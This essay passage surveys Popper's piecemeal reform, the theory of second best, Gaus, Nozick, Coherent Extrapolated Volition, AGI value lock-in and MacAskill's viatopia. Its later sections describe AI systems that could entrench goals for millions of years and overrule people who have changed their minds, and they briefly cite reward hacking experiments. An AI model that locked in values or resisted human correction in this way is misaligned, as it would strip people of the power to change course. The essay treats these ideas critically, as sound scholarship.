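Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering is hard to maintain on Popper's narrow view of rationality. If science can test only means, it cannot determine which evil piecemeal reformers should fight first, just as it cannot determine which ideal utopians should pursue.

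Popper would reply that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals, because those who suffer from evils are here to describe them. This is often true. Hardly anyone in the town will defend a leaking roof, whatever they think of the ideal home. But both sides in the dispute over abortion believe they are opposing a serious evil, and people who agree that poverty and crime are both bad may still disagree about which to spend money on. Evils are therefore easier to agree on only by degree. That is a good reason to start with leaking roofs, but piecemeal reform still requires value judgements.

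Popper also thought governments should reduce suffering and leave happiness to private effort. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone would have a duty to do so, since nobody would suffer afterwards. This is a little unfair to Popper, who meant his principle as a priority for democratic governments that have many other duties, but the objection fully applies to an optimiser programmed to minimise suffering.

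### Aims that change on the way

A planner may spend thirty years building towards an ideal and find that people no longer want it. Popper warned that a society that keeps changing its final aim may move in circles, because steps taken towards the old aim can lead away from the new one. To avoid this, leaders have to stop people from changing their minds, which he thought would take propaganda and force.

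Alexander illustrates the timescale with the Elizabeth Line, a single railway across London. People first suggested something like it in 1919, Parliament approved it in 2008, and it opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take generations, and each new leader might reject the previous leader's blueprint. If the plan has an 80% chance of surviving each decade, it has only about a 33% chance of surviving fifty years.

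Postwar British housing is a smaller example. Councils demolished terraced streets and moved families to new estates and tower blocks, which had bathrooms and more space. In *Family and Kinship in East London* (1957), Michael Young and Peter Willmott found that families who moved from Bethnal Green to an estate outside London saw much less of their relatives. By the 1970s, government policy favoured repairing old streets, but councils could not bring back the ones they had already demolished.

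A reformer can sensibly let the aim change as people learn, but the project then no longer follows a fixed blueprint. A machine could pursue one aim for a century, but only by overruling people who had changed their minds, which is one way to cause the "lock-in" of a society's values.

### When fixing one fault makes things worse

The best reply to Popper is the theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. It holds that if a society cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

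Suppose a factory is the only maker of a chemical. Buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs the factory 20 to make and does 40 of pollution damage to its neighbours, for which it pays nothing. Welfare is what the chemical is worth to buyers minus both costs:

W = 100Q − Q²/2 − 60Q = 40Q − Q²/2

Welfare is highest at 40 units, where it is 800. A monopolist expands output until the revenue from one more unit, 100 − 2Q, falls to its own cost of 20, which also happens at 40 units. The monopoly makes too little for its buyers, but the pollution is a reason to make less, so the two faults cancel out exactly.

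A reformer now breaks up the monopoly. Competition cuts the price from 60 to 20, and output doubles to 80. Buyers' gains rise from 800 to 3,200, but welfare falls to 0 because profits of 1,600 disappear and pollution damage doubles from 1,600 to 3,200. A reformer who looks only at prices will miss these losses and think the reform a great success.

The starting point in this example could not be improved. If each unit did only 30 of damage, reform could improve it, but neither of two obvious reforms would work alone.

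| Policy | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 40 | 1,200 |
| End the monopoly | 80 | 800 |
| Tax pollution at 30 a unit | 25 | 937.5 |
| Do both | 50 | 1,250 |

A reformer who tries each policy separately, and repeals it when welfare falls, will never reach the last row.

Popper's defenders can answer that the reformer's steps were too large. If the government lets in just enough competition to raise output from 40 to 41, welfare rises, and it keeps rising until output reaches 50. A price cap of 50 would achieve that output in a single reform. So piecemeal engineers can do well when they can adjust a policy gradually and measure everything that matters, including the pollution. But some reforms can't be made gradually. Sweden switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right early one Sunday in September 1967, since switching only some vehicles first, such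 as lorries, would have been dangerous.

The theory of second best is also a warning to utopian engineers. If parliament rejects one part of a blueprint, or one part proves impossible, the rest may be worse than the society it was meant to replace. This risk is greater for a planner who needs every part to work than for a reformer who changes two or three things.

Alexander concludes that Popper offered a false choice between fixing single problems and reconstructing everything. He describes a middle option, multifaceted social engineering, which treats connected problems together and accepts that things may get worse before they improve. The pollution example fits this description well. Popper was closer to this position than the contrast suggests. He wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* that a piecemeal engineer can keep an open mind about the scope of a reform, whereas the utopian has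 decided in advance that society needs complete reconstruction. Popper also used the distinction loosely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal while writing both books.

Alexander does not explain how a reformer can tell a temporary decline from a failed policy, and any government in trouble can claim that the decline is temporary.

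### Justice as a rugged landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus examined this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Like Alexander, he borrowed the idea of a landscape from biology. Each point on a map is a possible society, similar societies lie close together, and the height of a point shows how just that society is. On a smooth landscape with one peak, reformers can reach the top by continuing to walk uphill. On a rugged one, they may end up on a small hill from which every step leads down, while the highest peak lies across a valley. In the pollution example, changing nothing is a small hill, and making both reforms is the highest peak.

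Ruggedness comes from parts that interact. In a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, which Gaus used, a society has N features that can each be present or absent, and the contribution of each depends on K of the others. If K is zero, there is only one peak. If every feature depends on all the others, heights are in effect random. A society is then a peak if it is higher than its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so the average number of peaks is

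2ᴺ/(N + 1).

With 20 features, about 50,000 of the roughly one million possible societies are local peaks, meaning that no single change would improve them. A reformer who only makes improvements, one change at a time, will almost certainly stop at a peak that isn't the best one.

Gaus thought an ideal could guide reform only on a landscape between smooth and random, where societies that resemble the ideal tend to be fairly just but some steps toward it still make a society less just. On a smooth landscape, reformers don't need to know the ideal. On a random one, a society's closeness to the ideal is unrelated to how just it is, so a reform that brings a country nearer to it may do no good until the last step.

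People know most about societies like their own. They can judge quite well what a higher minimum wage would do, but can only guess how people would live without money or families. Gaus argued that we therefore often have to choose between a small improvement nearby, which we can judge well, and a distant ideal, which we can judge least well. He called his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* because people who pursue the ideal must sometimes give up clear gains in justice for something they barely understand.

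Planners who pick the distant society that seems best tend to overestimate it, because they select partly for their own errors. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the variance of their errors is nine times that of the real differences between societies, a society that seems 50 points better than average is, on average, only 5 points better. A sure gain of 6 points from reforming the existing society would be better, even before counting the harm done during the transition.

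Gaus's argument is weaker when people elsewhere already live in the distant society. In 1995 Taiwan replaced a patchwork of insurance schemes with a single national one, and coverage rose from under 60% of the population to over 90% in about a year. The change was large, but officials had studied health systems abroad and seen similar ones working, which is evidence that a planner designing a society nobody has lived in doesn't have.

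### Whether reform needs an ideal

Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that reformers do not need a theory of the perfect society. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Denali. Likewise, people can see that a country becomes more just when it ends slavery or prevents a famine, even if they disagree about the ideal. Reformers also could not use a theory of the perfect society to rank two imperfect ones, because each may fall short in a different way.

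A. John Simmons replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that comparing two lower peaks is not enough for people who want to reach the highest one, because the higher of the two may lie on a route that goes no further. For Simmons, a good reform has to be politically possible, morally permissible and likely to bring society closer to full justice. Reformers cannot judge the last of these without knowing what full justice is.

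The table shows where each of them is right. A reformer who compares only the next step with the present will stay at 1,200, as Simmons would expect. But the reformer can find the better policy by comparing all four rows, without knowing what a perfect economy would look like. Reformers need to look several steps ahead, which is less demanding than having a complete blueprint. If Simmons is right that some changes can't be undone, they need to look further ahead before making one.

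A long-term aim can also be a principle that does not describe a finished society. The British campaigners who formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787 believed that slavery was wrong. They attacked the trade first, hoping that this would weaken slavery itself. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Their principle helped the campaigners choose the order of their steps. *Principles and Policies* (2016) similarly argues that Popper's piecemeal engineering suits the search for policies in an imperfect world but does not necessarily remove the need for political ideals.

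### Testing a whole society in simulation

Popper thought nobody could have the knowledge needed for a complete redesign, because knowledge comes from experience and nobody had enough experience of planning on that scale. Alexander points out that this argument shows only that people lack the knowledge so far, although he thinks the Soviet failure is some evidence that they cannot get it. A powerful AI might get the experience another way, by testing complete designs on simulated people.

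Popper's argument about causes and effects is much weaker in a simulation. The planner can run the town with all five reforms, then run it again with the old bus routes, and compare the results. Thirty-two runs cover every combination of reforms without affecting any real residents. The planner could also find pairs of reforms that work only together, which real trials of one reform at a time would miss.

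These comparisons show what causes what in the model, but they apply to the real town only if the model correctly predicts how people respond to arrangements they have never experienced. The tax simulations described earlier gave conflicting results on whether taxes reduce output.

The model could choose between two designs without predicting everything, but its error in estimating the difference between them would have to be smaller than the real difference. Errors that affect both designs equally cancel out, so a model that overstates every income by 10% could still pick the better design. But the less two societies have in common, the fewer errors cancel, and a complete redesign has very little in common with the society it would replace.

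A complete design also has many parts. Suppose it has 100, and the simulation has a 99% chance of being right about each, independently of the others. The chance that it is right about all of them is about 37%. Raising this to 90% would require a 99.9% chance for each part. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, but 100 parts form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might interact as the monopoly and the pollution did.

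A wide search also makes rare errors more dangerous, as with the misplaced decimal point in the housing plans. If 1,000 of a million simulated designs would be disastrous and the simulation detects 99% of them, it misses ten, and the planner may well choose one of those.

Small errors can also grow. If an error of 1% in the first year grows by 20% each year, it reaches about 38% after twenty years. Errors in weather models grow too, but forecasters have still extended useful forecasts by about a day per decade, partly by checking them against the actual weather every day. Nobody could check a simulation of a complete redesign this way without first rebuilding a society.

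There is some evidence that language models can predict how people respond to things they have not seen before. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match, and newer models may do better. But most of these experiments measured people's answers shortly after they read a message, rather than following them through a change of home, job and school.

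Popper also argued, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that social events depend partly on future knowledge, and that nobody can predict in detail what people will discover without discovering it first. This limits any long simulation. An AI might make some of the discoveries itself, but the real society would also contain powerful AI systems, and the simulation would have to predict their discoveries too.

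Planners could realistically use simulation to decide what to try in one town before trying it anywhere else. This would help piecemeal engineers find reforms that work together, while still testing them with real residents.

Popper's other arguments hold even if the simulation is nearly perfect. The simulation can predict that the widow will complain about losing her neighbour, but someone still needs the power to move her. Officials who trust it may be more willing to ignore her complaint, since her distress was already included in the calculation that favoured the move. Ranking simulated societies also requires a social welfare function, so the simulation can't settle a dispute about which ends a society should pursue.

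The simulation might help with changing aims by predicting how people's values will shift during the reconstruction. Suppose it predicts that the present residents would hate the new estate for the rest of their lives, while their children, having grown up there, would not want to live anywhere else. The planner would know what both generations will want, but would still have to decide whose wishes count.

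## Proposals that leave the final order open

If a planner cannot choose between residents who would hate the new estate and children who would love it, the planner might let them decide. Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed specifying only a process through which people would work out over time how to live. Most of them want, as Popper did, to keep mistakes reversible. Such a process would still need rules and someone to enforce them.

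### A framework for many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. In the last part of the book, he added that this state would be a framework for utopias, because people could set up whatever communities they liked inside it. Bader's *The framework for utopia* describes this part as an attempt to show that the minimal state is inspiring as well as justified.

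Nozick left the final order open mainly because people differ. He listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and some thirty others, and doubted that any one society could be best for all of them. He also thought people were too complicated for anyone to design their ideal society in advance. He preferred to let people try many communities and abandon the bad ones, a process he called filtering. A community that suits nobody loses its members, and other communities copy one that thrives.

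Ana, Boris and Chloe, whose rankings of three housing plans formed a cycle, could gain by separating. If each person's favourite plan scores 1 and their least favourite 0, the best single plan, repair, gives the three a total of 1.9. If each lived in a separate town with their favourite plan, the total would be 3. If they all start in the repair town and moving lowers a person's score by 0.2, Ana stays because she would gain only 0.1 from her favourite plan, but Chloe would gain 1 and leaves, which brings the total to 2.7. If moving would lower Chloe's score by more than 1, perhaps because she has no savings and a sick mother nearby, the right to leave doesn't help her. The widow has a different problem, because a town that never demolishes streets is no use to her unless her neighbour moves there too.

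The framework fixes very little. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick wrote that respect for people's negative rights (rights not to suffer interference) is all that any society should demand by force. Communities decide everything else, so they may ban private property or require daily prayer, and *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that some would be highly illiberal. They may also refuse applicants, so someone who needs a lot of care might have the right to join any community but find none that will accept them.

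Children are harder to accommodate, because they never chose the community they grow up in. Nozick thought they must somehow learn about the alternatives, but admitted that their parents might want to keep this knowledge from them. The US Supreme Court faced the same conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). It let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although one justice objected that nobody had asked most of the children. Well over 80% of young Amish later choose to join the church. They may do so because the life is good, or because they have little schooling and would lose their families by leaving.

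Leaving can be expensive for adults too. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony, which held all property in common, could not claim a share of the farm they had worked on. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to, such as girls whose communities educate them poorly and marry them young. A state could make leaving easier by guaranteeing every child an education and every leaver some money, but it would need taxes and inspectors that Nozick's minimal state does not have.

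The state also has to be strong enough to stop a large community from conquering a small one, which means it could conquer them all. Nozick recognised the problem but said he had nothing to add to what others had written about federations and checks and balances. A learned model could help in a smaller way if people used it to find out what life is like in a community they have never visited, but whoever ran the model could then influence where they went.

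### What people would want if they knew more

Nozick's framework relies on the wishes people actually have, whereas the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a very powerful machine to act on better-informed wishes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take A, but his "volition", what he would choose if he knew the facts, is B.

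The machine would extrapolate everybody's volition in a similar way, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The third condition matters when someone has desires they reject. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and would later be horrified by the killing, the machine should not count it among his wishes. The last condition also requires the machine to model how people would change one another's minds.

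Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. A wish has "spread" if the machine cannot predict it, "muddle" if it contradicts itself, and "distance" if the person today would struggle to understand it. Wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little muddle or spread, and few people strongly oppose them. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing wishes. If the machine multiplied numbers by strength, the smaller group's wish would have to be more than six times as strong, and the machine would need the same comparisons between people that Harsanyi's weights require.

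The machine would need much less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Where human wishes diverge, it should leave the options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely and visibly.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the risk that human values won't converge among the proposal's main problems. A large 2020 survey of professional philosophers offers some weak evidence for this. Roughly a third leaned towards judging acts by their results, a third towards judging them by duties, and a third towards an ethics of good character, although all had studied the arguments. But philosophers are still ordinary people with limited time, and much of humanity has come to agree that slavery is wrong.

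If people's extrapolated wishes don't converge, the machine might do very little. Perhaps everyone would want to prevent famine and torture, but Ana, Boris and Chloe's combined rankings of the housing plans would still form a cycle. The machine would then enforce a few prohibitions and leave housing to the town council. That could be a very good result, but the machine would not have specified a social order.

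People's wishes might also converge on different things depending on how the machine extrapolates them. If it simulates someone hearing the case for equality before the case for liberty, that person may end up with different views than if the order were reversed. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different stable results, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He wanted programmers to choose only a starting process, which could then replace itself with whatever process people would prefer, but the original choice could still determine what replaced it.

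In Yudkowsky's example, a machine that extrapolated each individual separately might find that a six-month-old has no desire to become an adult human. He therefore preferred to begin with humanity's wishes taken together, even though a 95% majority could then impose its views on the rest.

Yudkowsky considered asking a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the machine. But an American from 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000 for allowing interracial marriage. A judge could therefore block moral progress, but without one there might be nobody to catch a disaster. Yudkowsky left open whether to include a judge, and soon called parts of his essay obsolete.

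Enforcement depends entirely on the machine and on the people who build it. An early reply, *SIAI CV critique*, predicted that the US government would, for national security reasons, take over any small group that came close to building such a machine. A government that did so might have no interest in extrapolating the wishes of its enemies.

### Why a mistake could last

Suppose an error in the goal costs society an amount L each year, and people have a chance p of correcting it in any given year. The expected total loss is

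L/p.

If an error has a 5% chance of ending each year, it lasts twenty years on average. If the chance is one in a million, it lasts a million years on average. Over that time, even a small annual loss adds up to an enormous one, and most of the people who would bear it have not been born yet.

In the past, there was always a significant chance that a social order would change. Dictators died, their successors wanted something else, officials reinterpreted old rules, and neighbours invaded. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do what human minds can do would remove most of these causes of change.

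A digital record can last indefinitely if machines keep several copies and repair damaged ones. Suppose there are eleven copies, each with a 1% chance of damage in a year, and every year a machine restores them all to whatever most of them contain. The chance that most of the copies are damaged in the same year is about one in 2.3 billion. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a war or a flaw in the shared software could damage all of them together.

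A text can survive while its interpretation changes, as has happened with old constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues would address this by preserving whole AI systems as well as texts. An institution could ask a stored system how its original values apply to a new case, and compare later systems with it to detect drift. Copies of the same AI could also replace human officials, who die and might disagree. They think that if the world's main economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

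Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that builders can make such AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, but experiments on reward hacking give some reason to doubt this. Holden Karnofsky had used a similar idea in his essays on why this may be "the most important century". In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues supplied a much fuller argument, but nobody can test a claim about a million years of stability. Even a 500-year lock-in would be bad, because it would outlive everyone who had agreed to it.

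### When a near miss may lose most of the value

A long-lasting order matters less if most decent societies are nearly as good as the best one. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that they probably are not. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their "best feasible future" is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. They measure value by comparing gambles, as Harsanyi did, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

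"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace on a restored Earth, and gives ways it could still go wrong. Its people might own vast numbers of digital minds that deserve rights, or ban some of the most valuable experiences. They might fill the world with blissful beings who achieve nothing, which would be a terrible waste if achievement matters. Most of them might not notice anything wrong. For most of history since farming began, people lived in societies with injustices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and many people, including some of the victims, did not think these were wrong.

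One flaw can do so much damage if value comes from several factors multiplied together. A society that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors has an average score of 0.8, but the product is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future in this example, is worth about 0.48. About 1.5% of futures in the model are worth at least half that much.

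These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If all five factors rose and fell together, perhaps because good institutions improve everything, about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The number of factors also depends partly on how they are divided. Splitting health into physical and mental health, each with the same spread from 0 to 1, halves the value of the average future without changing anything in the world.

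The scale matters even more. Taking the tenth root of the product turns 0.11 back into 0.8 without changing which of two futures is better, so the two scales disagree only about gambles. If 0.11 is right, people should give up a guaranteed society that does fairly well on everything for a 12% chance of a perfect one and an 88% chance of extinction, which few would do. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such conclusions are unintuitive and defend them with a broader survey of moral theories.

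*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing, which are easy to imagine. Letting factors fall below zero would not fix this, because the model multiplies them and two negatives make a positive, so adding cruelty to misery could improve the score. The critique also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be almost worthless compared with the best, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that our own world without any of its suffering might be a tiny fraction as good as the best future and still be wonderful.

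The survey of moral theories does not depend on the multiplication. If value grows in proportion to the resources a society uses well, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what humanity could, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value instead has an upper limit, a smaller society can come close to it. But if a theory with such a limit scores good and bad things separately, a tiny share of suffering in a vast civilisation can cancel most of the good.

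A theory that limits how good a future can be may make a mostly great future easier to reach if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this leads to a strange result. If a million galaxies of misery were balanced by a million galaxies of equally weighty happiness, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could change the whole from no better than extinction to mostly great.

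Their survey covers only theories that rank every pair of futures, including gambles. Berlin would reject this approach because he thought there was no common scale for such values. Their conclusion also depends on how a person who is unsure about ethics combines the theories. In one example, they divide belief equally among three theories, one that values common-sense utopia at almost nothing and two that value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which is high enough to count as a mostly-great future. They prefer methods that give more influence to the first, more demanding theory.

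If the target is narrow, society is unlikely to hit it by accident. That seems to support utopian engineering, but a planner with a blueprint could easily miss too, and lock-in would make the miss permanent. In *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will converge on the right values. They have more hope that the few who care most about doing good could trade with everyone else. For example, people who want a large garden on Earth might give up distant stars they would never use. The danger is that others would learn to extract concessions from those who care most about doing good by threatening to do things they hate.

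### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long period debating what a good future would be before committing to one.

The proposal is less detailed about who would stop people from acting early. One country or company that began settling other star systems could decide much of the future while everyone else was still deliberating. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson objected that many small, ordinary choices also add up to irreversible changes, so preventing such changes would take a world government that controlled much of life. That government might be reluctant to end the reflection.

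MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but know that higher ground would give them a better view. He no longer assumes that the reflection must take long, because very capable AI could do a lot of thinking quickly.

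MacAskill rejects blueprints because earlier generations were confident about ideal societies that now look awful. He also thinks piecemeal reform is not enough, because advanced AI will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them. One of his examples is the choice between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser first. Popper's approach offers more guidance here than MacAskill allows, since reformers could begin with the worst evil and could consider large reforms. But beginning with the worst evil gives them no way to weigh today's diseases against a mistake that might last for centuries.

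Viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people later decide to pursue, such as material wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange debate so that better arguments tend to win. MacAskill calls this list provisional. His other essays up to April 2026 address parts of the question, including how to design an international AI project, but there is still no one to enforce the list.

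The exact definition of viatopia is less cautious than MacAskill's list, which requires low catastrophic risk. A society meets the definition if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would therefore qualify, while one certain to become a peaceful, happy place worth 45% of the best future would not. Anyone checking a society against the definition would also need to estimate the value of its possible futures, which requires the social welfare function that viatopia was meant to postpone.

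MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. A reader of the newsletter version of his proposal, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, objected that "we" have never agreed on much, so a useful consensus is itself a utopian hope. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues more optimistically that most people are satisfied once they have enough, so a society made rich by AI could please them and still leave room for reflection. This might win their support for the early stages, but contented people may also see little reason to reflect, or to object when somebody else makes the important decisions.

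### What openness costs

All these proposals have to settle some ethical questions before the open part begins.

| Proposal | Fixed at the start | Who enforces it | Someone with reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Rights against force, theft and fraud, and the right to leave | A minimal state | A person who thinks the rich owe the poor support wherever they live |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them | A very powerful machine | A believer who puts scripture above human wishes |
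| Long reflection | Safety first, and no irreversible choices during the debate | Probably something like a world government | A patient who needs a risky new technology now |
| Viatopia | Low risk, wealth, open debate and many remaining options | Not yet specified | A person who is sure the best society is already known |

A defender can reply that a framework is still fairer than a blueprint if it leaves people more room to live by their own values. These proposals do leave most people in the table more room, since the believer can worship under any of them. But the framework is still not neutral, because someone who thinks free debate destroys faith will see viatopia's open debate as itself a harm.

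Waiting also has a price. Suppose a town must choose between two irreversible plans, and the right one makes life worth 1 a year and the wrong one 0. It has a 50% chance of choosing correctly today and would have an 80% chance after ten years of study, during which life is worth 0.3 a year. Over T years, acting now is worth 0.5T on average, and waiting is worth

10 × 0.3 + 0.8(T − 10) = 0.8T − 5.

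Waiting is better if T is more than about 17 years. A plan that will last a century easily passes that threshold, but the widow may not have 17 years left. Delay matters even less on the longest timescales. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. His calculation gives most weight to people who do not exist yet, but about 60 million people die each year, some of them from diseases that faster research might cure.

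A society with no fixed destination may also drift somewhere nobody would have chosen. MacAskill has suggested that if people can move freely between communities, the best ones will win out over time. But communities also grow by having more children. If one community begins with 1% of the population and grows by 2% a year, while the rest grow by 0.5%, it will become the majority after about 310 years, even if it never persuades an outsider to join. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention the opposite danger, that a society might fear moral error so much that it stifles the freedom it needs to improve.

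Capture could happen much faster than drift. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a tiny group could end up controlling most of the resources of space if the law lets whoever arrives first claim them. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his general view is that nobody knows how far people can deliberately improve the long-term future. A framework that cannot restrain its most powerful members would be a clear example of that problem.

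Protecting openness from capture requires some lock-in. MacAskill's list for viatopia includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its institutions, and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he called the need to fix some things to keep others open the "lock-in paradox". Germany's 1949 constitution does something similar on a small scale by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, while leaving almost everything else to voters. German judges can still reinterpret those words as views change, and the people could adopt a new constitution. A machine that enforced its builders' understanding of openness for a million years might prevent both. One of MacAskill's readers suggested keeping every answer provisional forever, but a majority could then vote to abolish that arrangement too.
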